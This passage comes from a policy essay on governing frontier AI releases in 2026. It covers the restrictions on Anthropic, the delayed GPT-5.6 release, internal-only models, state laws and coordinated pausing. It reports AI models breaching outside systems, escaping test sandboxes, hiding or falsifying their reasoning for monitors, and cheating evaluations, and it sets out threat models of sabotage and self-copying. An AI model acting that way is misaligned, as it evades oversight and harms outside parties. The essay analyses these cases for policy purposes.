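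In his letter, Lutnick listed three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releases, and to report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick gave no criteria for reimposing them and no way to appeal.

### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

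Two weeks after the order to Anthropic, OpenAI was ready to release GPT-5.6. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked the company to release it first to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Lutnick also spoke with Altman on June 24. According to Axios' source, Lutnick wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model.

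The officials cited no law, and the evidence was the model's general ability, which Axios' source called "Mythos-like". OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) reported that the strongest version was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of exploiting software flaws and used only about a third as many output tokens. But the model had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold. In OpenAI's tests on two web browsers, it found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack by itself.

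The preview began on June 26 with around 20 companies. The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* reported that the government had approved each of them by name. OpenAI said only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. Both accounts could be true, but the government would have much more power if it could reject companies than if it was only told which ones were taking part.

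CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On July 7, a source told Axios that OpenAI had the go-ahead for a broad launch. GPT-5.6 became public on July 9, after 13 days. Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) attributes the decision to the additional testing and meetings, and does not mention a score the model had to reach.

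Thirteen days was too short for defenders to repair much. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, a defender with Mythos Preview needs about ten weeks to ship a patch for a single flaw. The delay was more useful for testing the safeguards, and OpenAI also wanted to see whether they hindered legitimate users. The company said this kind of government process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders.

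### Whether a company could refuse

A White House official objected to reports that the government had cleared GPT-5.6. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios, adding that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. This was formally correct for GPT-5.6, because OpenAI had agreed to a request.

A request works as a requirement if the consequences of refusing are severe enough. When OpenAI received the request, the Commerce Department had just shown that it could take a competitor's best models off the market in an evening. Bove cites a Politico report that officials had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that Amodei had resisted. That request presumably came before June 12, because Anthropic had nothing left to withdraw after that. If so, Anthropic received an order after refusing a request, and OpenAI could infer that the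 same might happen to it.

OpenAI probably had reasons to cooperate besides fear. Axios' source says the company had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's suspension. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) warn clients of the law firm Skadden that companies that stay out may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or becoming trusted partners. A company preparing to go public also doesn't want investors to wonder whether the government might shut off its main product.

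In both cases, the company needed the government's agreement in practice. Spencer Fane calls the voluntary framework "coercive in practice" for much the same reason. The arrangement was in some ways worse than a licensing system, because a company that applies for a license usually knows what it has to show, can expect an answer by a certain date, and can appeal a refusal. Anthropic and OpenAI had none of these assurances. Anthropic let the government test Fable's safeguards before the launch and still lost the right to sell the model three days later.

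The public didn't get the benefits of a licensing system either, because the government had no duty to examine a dangerous model or to explain why it had allowed one to be released.

### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The administration had drafted the framework by August 4, when several major technology companies went to Washington to review it. The administration did not intend to publish the document, according to Forlini (2026) in Fortune. Two days later, Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting had agreed to the arrangement. The public and much of the industry still didn't know which models the framework covered, what the thresholds were, or who the trusted partners would be.

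The government has good reason to keep the tests secret, because companies could train their models to do well on a published test and some of the tasks might teach attackers something. This doesn't explain why the procedure has to be secret too, since the government could publish the deadlines, the rules for choosing partners and the way to contest a decision without revealing any test questions. In a letter of September 9, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, asked Trump to publish the framework.

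Secrecy also makes it easy to change the rules. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the government could widen or narrow the review without telling anyone, and could use its early access to win concessions from developers. A small developer can ask whether its model is covered, but it can't work this out in advance to plan a release date. Customers and researchers can't look up whether Astra, released a month after the August meeting, counted as a covered frontier model.

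### Amodei's proposal for required testing

In June, Anthropic objected to how the government had used its power. The company's June 12 statement supported letting the government block unsafe releases, as long as a law set out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the law should require testing of frontier models, as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does for airplanes.

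He proposes that any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power be tested by a qualified third party for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The tester could be a government agency or a private organization that the government authorizes and inspects. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the release. Developers would also have to protect their weights and promptly report serious incidents.

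Amodei previously preferred laws that only made companies disclose their safety practices, because nobody knew enough about the risks to write good rules. He thinks Mythos Preview changed that. He also thinks some future systems may be more like nuclear materials than airplanes and need stricter rules than these.

The June order offers what Qi's model would call a waiting period, while Amodei wants a minimum standard, which was the best policy in that model. But the regulator has to be able to measure what it cares about, and the Fable case shows how hard that is even for a single jailbreak. Anthropic is developing a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google that would rate a jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. Amazon's technique would presumably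 have scored low on added ability, since older models could do the same things.

Most of the objections come from critics writing about the June restrictions, not Amodei's proposal, but the objections apply to both.

Large companies might use the rules to protect themselves from competitors. Anthropic already runs many such tests and has offered to contribute its own to a common standard, so its rivals might have to pass tests that Anthropic helped write. A threshold based on computing power exempts small developers until they try to catch up, but the cost of testing then burdens them more than it does companies with trillion-dollar valuations. Developers who publish their weights have a bigger problem, because a very capable open-weight model may never pass if the testers take into account that anyone can remove its safeguards. That could be the right result for the most dangerous models,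 but it would also remove Anthropic's cheapest competitors.

Companies may also learn to pass the tests without making their models safer, a concern that Siméon Campos, who founded an AI start-up, raised in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*. Secret tests make it harder for a company to prepare its model for particular questions, but a model may still detect a test and behave better than usual. If developers can choose among private testers, they may also prefer the least demanding one. In response, Amodei proposes that the government inspect the testers, and these inspections would have to be strict enough to deter leniency.

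Delay is a more serious problem. Suppose, for illustration, that an agency can examine two models at a time, takes 30 days over each, and receives three a month. After a year, 12 models would be waiting, and a new one would wait six months for its turn. In the same essay, Amodei raises a similar concern about medicine. Drug approval in the United States and Europe typically takes seven to eight years, and he fears that AI will produce so many new drugs that regulators are overloaded. He doesn't explain why an AI regulator would avoid this problem. Private testers would help, because the government could authorize more of them as demand grew.

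He is more candid about the danger of testing for the wrong things. He thinks, based on Anthropic's experience with its own policy, that a fixed list of requirements could lead companies to spend 95% of their effort on items that turn out to matter very little. A company can rewrite its policy in a week, but Congress might take years to correct a law. He would therefore limit the law to four dangers.

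The government might also use the power to favor its friends. Amodei wants protection against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions, but he doesn't say what form it would take. Earlier in 2026 the Defense Department labeled his own company, Anthropic, a supply chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Any official who can block a release for safety reasons can also block one to punish a company and claim safety as the reason. Published standards, written reasons and a right to go to court would make this harder, but the June suspension came with none of them.

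Sacks's broader objection was that the restrictions could lose the United States its lead over China. A fixed delay is less harmful than this suggests, because if every release comes 30 days later and companies keep developing in the meantime, the delays don't add up from one model to the next. In June, Axios cited two evaluations that found Chinese systems level with the best American ones in cybersecurity. If so, even 30 days would matter. But in October, Barry's comparison put the best open model 26 to 30 weeks behind, about seven times as long as the delay. An unpredictable backlog would do much more damage than a fixed wait.

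### The White House Accord and the Paris Call

By September several companies had admitted that their models had broken into other people's systems during tests. The administration responded with a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). Trump signed it on September 29 with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI.

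*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) sets out the accord's four layers. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and after release, and prevent them from hacking into systems unintentionally. An internal team should check that these controls work, and so should an independent outside auditor. A committee of independent board members should receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems they reveal.

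The outside audit could be the most valuable part. Anthropic's own policy, for example, guarantees an outside review only in limited circumstances. The board committee could also help when executives ignore safety warnings, a problem that became public the same day. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. It is harder for executives to keep such warnings from directors who hear them from the safety team, though the directors may be just as reluctant to delay a product.

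The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people might oversee it (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The signatories accepted that it may make sense to write the measures into law one day. Sacks treated the accord as proof that companies were taking responsibility, while Amodei called it "a start". The accord has no deadline or penalty, so its effect will depend on whether anyone outside the companies learns what the auditors conclude.

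The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of November 9, is international but requires even less. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines and no common limit on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

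### Who decides, and who else has to comply

| | Who decides | What triggers review | Time limit | What happens on failure | Are rivals held to the same rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **June 2 order** | The NSA director decides which models are covered; the company decides on release | Cyber ability above a classified threshold | Up to 30 days before partners get the model, none after that | No consequence in the order | Any developer can join; none has to |
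| **Order to Anthropic** | The Commerce Department | A report of one jailbreak | None | The company needs a license for foreign users | No, it named one company |
| **Request to OpenAI** | White House offices and the Commerce Department | "Mythos-like" ability | None | Unclear | No, it concerned one company |
| **Amodei's proposal** | The government, using outside test results | Computing power used in training | None in the essay | The government can block or reverse the release | Yes at home; abroad only if other countries agree |
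| **White House Accord** | The company and its board | Training or deploying a frontier model | None | The board committee sees that the company fixes the problem | Only the six companies that signed |
| **Paris Call** | The company | Its own view of when testing is appropriate | None | No penalty | Only signatories |

The last column matters because a rule that binds one company can benefit another. In the earlier invented example, two labs that both release early keep 60 each and cause 200 of expected harm. If the government makes only one of them wait, expected harm falls to 120, but that lab keeps 34 and its rival keeps 94. If both have to wait, each keeps 68 and expected harm falls to 40. Making both labs wait is better for the public and for both labs than having no rule, but a lab has a strong reason to oppose a rule that covers only itself.

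The administration stopped Fable with a legal order and two weeks later asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. It thus treated the two leading American companies somewhat alike, though OpenAI faced only a request. It had no similar power over foreign developers, and no American review could have stopped Z.ai from publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 in August. That model's cyber abilities were comparable to those of Mythos Preview. Amodei wants democracies to adopt compatible rules and gradually bring in other countries, but open-weight models are months behind the leading models, and agreement on rules could take longer than that.

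Companies also control when most of these reviews start. CAISI could test GPT-5.6 in June because OpenAI had told the government about the model and wanted to sell it. The June order gives the government 30 days before a developer's planned release, so a company that plans no release never has to set a date for those 30 days to start.

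## Powerful models that are used inside a company but never released

A company can avoid most of these rules by never releasing its model. It can still use the model to write software, generate training data and do research, and outsiders may not learn that the model exists. A strict release rule could therefore give a company one more reason to use its best model only internally.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that selling access to a model would earn a company 50, but that rivals would learn enough from the model to cost the company 30. Releasing the model is worth 20 more than using it only internally. The company would still release it if a government review added costs of 10, but if the review added 25, the company would keep the model private and avoid the review. Customers then couldn't misuse the model, but any danger from the company's own use would remain, and no outsider would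 check it.

### Dangers that don't depend on customers

In January 2025 METR argued that a company can endanger the public just by having a powerful AI model. Cars and toys, by contrast, mainly endanger the people who use them, so testing them before release makes sense. Thieves could steal a model's weights. Employees could misuse the model for their own ends, and even if they didn't, a few people would be deciding in secret how to use something very powerful. The model could also pursue goals that nobody gave it, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to computers outside the company's control.

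Theft is the hardest of these dangers to end. Even after a company stops using a model internally, someone can steal its weights for as long as they exist.

METR still thinks companies need to test models before release to prevent misuse by customers. But it also wants them to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use at the latest, and to avoid training models that their safeguards couldn't handle. Laboratories that study dangerous pathogens have to take strong security measures long before anyone uses the results, and METR thinks the same should apply to AI that could automate AI research or help build biological weapons.

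METR's argument was mostly about the future when it was written. The events of 2026 strongly support one part of it, because models acted against outsiders before they were released. There is much less public evidence of stolen weights or of employees misusing a private model, though both would be easy to conceal.

### How private use could extend a lead

Stix and colleagues added a competitive argument in April 2025. Researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable workers. If a model can do part of their work, the company gets its next model sooner, and that model can do more of the work. Stix and colleagues expected a "winner takes all" dynamic, in which the leading companies are also the best placed to extend their lead. They thought companies might then cut back on releases to gain an advantage over competitors.

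In another invented example, two companies have models with capabilities of 12 and 10. Each month, a company's capability grows by 5% of the capability of the best model it can use. If the leader keeps its models private, each company can use only its own. After two years they reach 38.7 and 32.3, so the gap has grown from 2 to about 6.5. If the leader releases every new model immediately, the follower can use it for research too, so both improve by the same amount each month. After two years the follower reaches 36.7, and the gap is still 2.

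Measured in time, though, the private lead stays the same. The follower is 3.7 months behind at the start and after two years, because from each level of capability it improves as fast as the leader did. Releasing the models would have cut the lead to 1.1 months. In this example, secrecy preserves the lead in time, while the gap in capability grows. To lengthen its lead in time as well, the leader would need something that the follower won't have when it reaches the same level, such as more computing power.

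A lack of money may limit this strategy, because research takes an enormous amount of computing and a company that releases nothing has no income from customers to pay for it. Stix and colleagues' prediction is most plausible for a company that expects its private models to become very valuable soon and can persuade investors to wait.

AI already does a lot of the work at Anthropic. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*. Charnock and colleagues cite a fourfold average increase in productivity among staff who used Claude Mythos Preview. In August, however, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early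 Signs* (2026).

The last two figures are compatible. If AI speeds up tasks fourfold, and those tasks used to take 60% of a project's time, the project now takes 55% as long and goes about 1.8 times as fast. The other 40% of the original time might be spent waiting for experiments to finish or deciding which ones to run. The difference between speeding up tasks and speeding up whole projects matters for Anthropic's policy, because its promises to delay apply only to models that could replace its researchers or that help double the pace of AI progress.

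### Anthropic's Model 2

The 186-page document that Anthropic published on August 14 contained an example of what Stix and colleagues had predicted. It described an unreleased model, Model 2, as a "noticeable improvement" for many tasks inside the company. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reported that staff used Model 2 and Mythos 5 "heavily" for coding, generating data and agentic tasks. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2 and told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions that it doesn't intend to release.

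*Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's commentary on the document, says Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on an index of general capability, or about a month of progress. But it did much better on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, scoring 62.8% against 50.3% for Mythos 5. The commentary suggests that Anthropic may have specialized the model for internal work, or may have thought it too dangerous to release or too useful to competitors.

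A private model that is particularly good at AI research fits the argument about compounding. Still, this is one model with a modest lead, and Anthropic kept releasing other models. It later released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which it described as having the strongest overall cyber abilities of any model it had released. There is also no evidence that government review led Anthropic to keep Model 2 private. The timing would fit, since the document covers events up to July 15, two weeks after the government lifted its restrictions on Fable and Mythos, but Anthropic gave a more ordinary explanation that may well be true.

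The safety assessment is more worrying than the size of the lead. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. It was also less confident than before in its assessment of Model 2, because its most concrete tests no longer measured improvements in models' abilities. Staff were relying heavily on Model 2 even though the company had become less able to measure what it could do.

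Anthropic considered eight ways a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe. In six of them, the model would act inside the company that built it, and customers wouldn't be involved. It could, for example, deliberately do poor safety research, hide weaknesses in code or run a copy of itself without permission.

Outsiders have had some chance to check Anthropic's reasoning. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined the company's February case that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR had access to non-public material and concluded that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support this claim. That doesn't mean the risk was high, but readers of the public version alone would have had even less evidence. The trust that helps govern Anthropic could have asked for an outside review of the August document, but thezvi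 notes that it hadn't.

The public also learns about private models late. Anthropic publishes a report every three to six months, and the August one was a month out of date when it appeared. On that schedule, a company could use a new model for four to seven months before outsiders read about it.

### Models that reached outside systems

According to Axios, the unreleased OpenAI models that breached Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 also breached OpenAI's internal systems, and researchers later discovered that the agents had built their own message board. Anthropic and Meta reported that their models had escaped from test environments too. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their evaluations while they added monitoring and other safeguards.

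Release rules are poorly suited to preventing these accidents, since companies have to test a model before deciding whether to release it. A rule that requires more testing could cause more accidents unless it also sets standards for isolating the model. The danger also continues after release. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and both models had users outside the companies by the time Axios reported the actions.

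Companies may not notice such accidents either. The commentary on Anthropic's document says that the company's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation and attacked real websites in three cases. Anthropic discovered this only when it reviewed old tests after the events at OpenAI. Anthropic argues that its private models are safe partly because monitoring would catch serious misbehavior, and its late discovery of these incidents is a good reason to doubt that.

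Three attacks in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000. If every run carried the same risk, a company that examined 1,000 runs would have a 2% chance of seeing an attack. A model in heavy internal use may do far more than 1,000 tasks, so a fault too rare to appear in a short test can still appear during that use.

### When staff think a model is too unsafe to release

In November 2026, Mills described a debate inside Anthropic and OpenAI about whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. More than two dozen people familiar with the discussions said the companies had private models far more powerful than their public ones, and that the private models were difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

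They are concerned partly because training rewards models for passing tests, and more capable models get better at cheating to earn the reward. Sources also said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version for the people monitoring them. The sources are anonymous, and it isn't clear how many employees hold each view. But if they are right that models hide their reasoning, this weakens one of the main ways companies supervise their models, including OpenAI's monitoring of Astra.

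Keeping a model internal reduces some dangers but can make others worse. It stops outsiders from using the model to attack hospitals, for example, as long as nobody steals it. But if the danger is that the model deceives people and resists control, keeping it internal leaves it where it may have the most power and the fewest safeguards, with fewer people looking for its faults.

Anthropic's spokesperson similarly told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company said that its responsibility begins in training and includes its own use of models, and that it had delayed pre-training a recent model to improve security. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. That statement doesn't address the concern about internal use, although OpenAI had restricted its own work with Astra in August.

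Some people argue that companies should keep their strongest models to themselves and sell products based on them, in fields such as science and mathematics. The public would get some of the benefits, and customers would find it harder to misuse the models. But the companies would also have abilities that nobody else had. Stix and colleagues worry that rapid, secret progress could let a company gain power unnoticed and eventually disrupt democratic institutions. Nothing in 2026 went that far, but this plan might make the gap in access between the companies and everyone else permanent.

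### Results from models that nobody outside can use

A company can publish what a model produces without giving anyone access to the model. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about the distribution of prime numbers that had been unproved for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other mathematical problems. These results benefit people who will never use the models, and rivals and governments can also use them to estimate how capable the private models are.

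The results produced with unreleased models are sometimes dangerous themselves. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, which researchers at each company had found separately while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's standards for post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist attacks by quantum computers.

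The companies tightened security around their most capable models and restricted access to the findings. They would not publish their methods or say exactly when they had made the discoveries. Rules about release usually concern access to a model, but here someone who had never used the model could do harm if they learned what it had found. A finding may also be much easier to steal than the model's weights, because a person might be able to remember it or write it down in a few pages.

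These weaknesses take longer to repair than an ordinary software flaw because they are in the mathematics. A developer can't fix them with a small patch, and everyone who relies on the affected methods has to move to new ones. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to need several years to move their own systems and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Organizations with less money and fewer engineers will probably need longer.

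This is the best recent argument for letting companies use powerful models privately. The weaknesses already existed, and the companies' tests gave defenders a chance to act before a hostile group exploited them. The statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies also say they reported the weaknesses promptly to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose.

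But outsiders can't verify how prompt the companies were, because the dates are secret. The companies also added safeguards to the models their own staff use, to keep those models from helping to develop new attacks. That is a sensible precaution, since staff access needs limits as well as customer access.

### What the laws require

California's SB 53 covers internal use of frontier models, which makes it more useful here than a law that only mentions release. According to the copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), a large developer's published safety framework must explain how the developer reviews risks before releasing a frontier model or using one "extensively internally". The framework must also cover how the developer secures unreleased weights and manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around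 human oversight.

The public learns much less about an internal model than about a released one. Under SB 53, a developer must publish a report on a model's risks when it deploys the model. To "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party, and giving it to outsiders mainly for testing doesn't count. For internal use, the developer only has to send the state a confidential summary of any risk assessment, every three months or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing. These summaries are exempt from California's public records law. SB 53 didn't require Anthropic to publish a transparency report on Model 2 because no third party could use the model.

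The duty to report accidents is also narrow. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the risk has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also qualify, if it does so outside a test meant to provoke the deception and materially increases catastrophic risk.

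The attack on Hugging Face would probably not have qualified unless the models had deceived OpenAI in this way, since nobody has reported injuries or damage on that scale. The discovery of weak cryptography doesn't fit the definition either, because finding a weakness isn't an accident. The state depends mostly on companies choosing to tell it about events like these.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, resembles the California law. Kwon and Casper compared the two with the EU's rules as they stood in January 2026:

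| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Does it cover internal use?** | Yes, but it doesn't define "extensively" | Yes, with the same undefined term, but only within New York | Apparently, if a company puts an AI system into service for its own use |
| **What do regulators receive?** | Summaries of risk assessments, usually quarterly | Quarterly summaries | A general safety framework, and a detailed report when a model goes on the market |
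| **When must a company report an incident?** | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Throughout the model's life |
| **Which changes to a model require a new assessment or disclosure?** | Undefined between regular reports | Undefined between regular reports | Material changes, as judged by the company |

New York requires developers to register, which helps the state know whom to ask, but doesn't require them to register each internal model. New York also lacks California's whistleblower protections, which could be a serious gap because employees may be the only people who can contradict a company's account. Neither state independently verifies the summaries.

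The EU's detailed reports would be very informative for a model like Model 2. Charnock and colleagues note that these reports must describe how a company has used a model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. But Kwon and Casper find that a company must provide this report when it places a model on the market. A company that never sells the model may have to provide only the general framework.

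### Where research ends and deployment begins

A company can describe almost any internal use of AI as research. Lawmakers have good reasons to exempt research, because scientists need to build and study a model to learn whether it is safe, and a full review of every experiment would be slow and mostly pointless. But if the exemption lasts as long as the company calls the model experimental, the company could use it for years without a review.

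Kwon and Casper consider a model internally deployed, rather than still in development, once it is performing tasks and creating value. By that standard, Anthropic had clearly deployed Model 2, but Anthropic described it as an exploratory version from its standard research process. Both descriptions can be accurate, so lawmakers have to specify which one counts under the law.

The EU's research exemption applies only to AI systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. Anthropic would probably have trouble claiming it for a model that writes code for a commercial business. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts and found that most used "deploy" in a way that could include more than a public or commercial release. The definition in California's SB 53 leaves less room for that reading because it requires a third party.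 The law covers internal use only where it mentions such use separately.

A law could avoid arguments about how a project is labeled by listing events that require a review. For example, a company might need a review before more than a certain number of employees use a model, or before the model can change the code that trains its successor. The thresholds would be somewhat arbitrary, and a company could stay just below them. But a regulator could check them more easily than it could decide whether a project was really research.

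In other industries, government oversight begins before a product reaches the market. Kwon and Casper point out that American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and that drug companies must submit detailed plans before testing a drug on people. Stix and colleagues want AI companies to check a model for scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend) before staff use it. They also propose limits on which employees get access, an internal board and a separate team to supervise use, and emergency plans that companies would prepare with governments.

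They suggest that governments could offer companies benefits, such as access to energy or help with security, in return for information. This is a better incentive than a strict release rule alone, because a company would gain by telling the government about a private model. In the invented example at the start of this section, the company hid its model to save 25. It would have no reason to hide the model if the review also applied to internal use, or if the government's help was worth more than the review cost.

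### What companies could disclose

Laws that require a summary give little detail about what it should contain. In April 2026 Charnock and colleagues proposed a detailed list, which would apply to any model that does privileged work, such as AI research, safety testing or running the systems that train models.

| Subject | What the company would disclose |
|---|---|
| **Capabilities** | How its internal models are related to its released ones |
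| | Their scores on a few public tests relevant to automating AI research |
| | The share of internal computing for running models that goes to them |
| | Areas in which they are far ahead of public models, such as cyberattacks |
| **Use** | The kinds of tasks they do |
| | Whether they usually work for seconds, minutes, hours or days without human steering |
| | The share of changes to frontier training that a human expert reviews, and how |
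| **Safeguards** | The measures in place, such as monitoring, logs and human approval |
| | How staff have tried to defeat those measures |
| | Results of tests for misalignment and for how easy the models are to monitor |
| **Governance** | Which uses the company forbids |
| | Its rules for employees and its channels for reporting incidents |
| | Which worrying behaviors it watches for, and what it would do about them |
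| | How it reviews and updates its practices |
| | Roughly how many employees have access, and how senior they are |

The questions about use are probably the most valuable. A high test score means little if staff only use the model to summarize meetings, while a less capable model could do damage if it worked for days on the next model's training without anyone reviewing its changes. Test scores are also becoming less informative. Charnock and colleagues warn that the strongest models may score close to the maximum on the tests they recommend, and Anthropic had a similar problem with its tests for Model 2.

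Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some of the answers confidential. Naming a model's family could reveal a new training run long before the model is released. Describing in detail how staff use it could show competitors where AI is most useful in research. A precise description of the safeguards could help an attacker, or the model itself, get around them.

Charnock and colleagues would restrict sensitive details to regulators and auditors, and would let a company delay some other disclosures. For instance, it could tell auditors immediately which family a model belongs to and tell the public a little later. The company would update test scores after each major change to an internal model, or every 90 days if that came sooner. Outsiders would then have much more recent information than they would get from a report every six months.

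Embarrassment is a weaker reason for secrecy. A company may not want to admit that its models work for long periods with little supervision. Charnock and colleagues accept that a regulator may object even if the reporting is confidential, but argue that it is in the company's interest to learn of any objection before an accident. They are probably right about the long run, though a manager who expects an investigation soon may disagree.

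Confidential access can also produce better information than a written summary. David Rein, a METR employee, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents and found several weaknesses that Anthropic's staff hadn't found. Even an honest report by the company would have left them out. The outside audits in the White House Accord could also find such weaknesses if companies give the auditors similar access.

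## Agreements among companies to slow down together

A company can avoid release rules by keeping its model private, so some proposals limit development instead, for example by capping how capable a model may become or how much computing power a company may use to improve it. Such limits would also slow the race, while a release delay leaves a company free to train its next model.

A company that slows down alone may fall behind a rival, so most of these proposals involve several companies. Their supporters use the term "pacing" for deliberately limiting how fast frontier capability advances so that safety work can keep up.

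### Coordinated pausing

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) sets out an early version in five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers evaluate frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops developing and releasing similar models, restricts access to those already on sale, and stops publishing related research.
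3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on their own similar models.
4. The first developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the models meet a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

Since one company's failed test makes them all pause, each company has a reason to share safety methods with its rivals. But a company that is behind might welcome a pause as a chance to catch up, and the leading company might dishonestly trigger one to hold the others back.

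Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ mainly in who is in charge:

| Version | Who tells other developers | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Voluntary** | The developer, by publishing its results | Nobody, though the public can apply pressure | Each developer |
| **Contract** | The developer | The other developers, through agreed penalties | The developers together |
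| **Shared auditor** | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| **Law** | The regulator | The regulator | The regulator |

A contract is more reliable than public pressure, but a company could still pay the penalty and continue. Alaga and Schuett consider the shared auditor the most promising version in the near term, because one organization could examine every company's models and would run the same tests on them. They think the law should eventually require pauses.

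August 2026 would have been a good time to use the scheme. If OpenAI's warning about Astra's cyber abilities had counted as a failed test, Anthropic would have had to pause work on similar models. Anthropic instead published its case against pausing a week later. Alaga and Schuett leave open how to decide which models are similar, and a company in Anthropic's position would have a strong incentive to argue that its models were different.

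### The problem with competition law

Competitors who agree to hold back a product may be breaking the law. The EU's founding treaties prohibit companies from making agreements that restrict competition, and the Sherman Act in the United States prohibits unreasonable restraints of trade. Alaga and Schuett warn that American courts may not accept public benefit as a defense.

The invented example of two labs shows why an authority might be suspicious. If both labs wait until month 6, each keeps 68 instead of 60, and customers get the models three months later. The agreement reduces accidents, but it also raises the companies' profits at their customers' expense, as a cartel does.

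Companies could lower the legal risk by making separate promises without discussing them with each other. An auditor could pass on news of a failed test, so that competitors never have to talk directly. The companies would also have to avoid agreeing on prices or output, or retaliating against companies that stay out. These precautions weaken the agreement, because a company that can't discuss its rivals' plans has less assurance that they will stop too.

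A government exemption from antitrust law would help more, and other industries have had such exemptions. Gan (2026) points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that the US Justice Department already judges qualifying joint work on standards case by case. That leaves companies uncertain about their legal position. According to a law firm that Gan cites, even the regular meetings on safety standards under the White House Accord may raise antitrust concerns.

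### "Pacing the Frontier"

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face and another on Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On July 28, employees of the leading companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a one-sentence statement asking the US government for help.

More than 1,200 AI workers at Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta urged the government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They did not call for an immediate pause. The tools would be for slowing down if that became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

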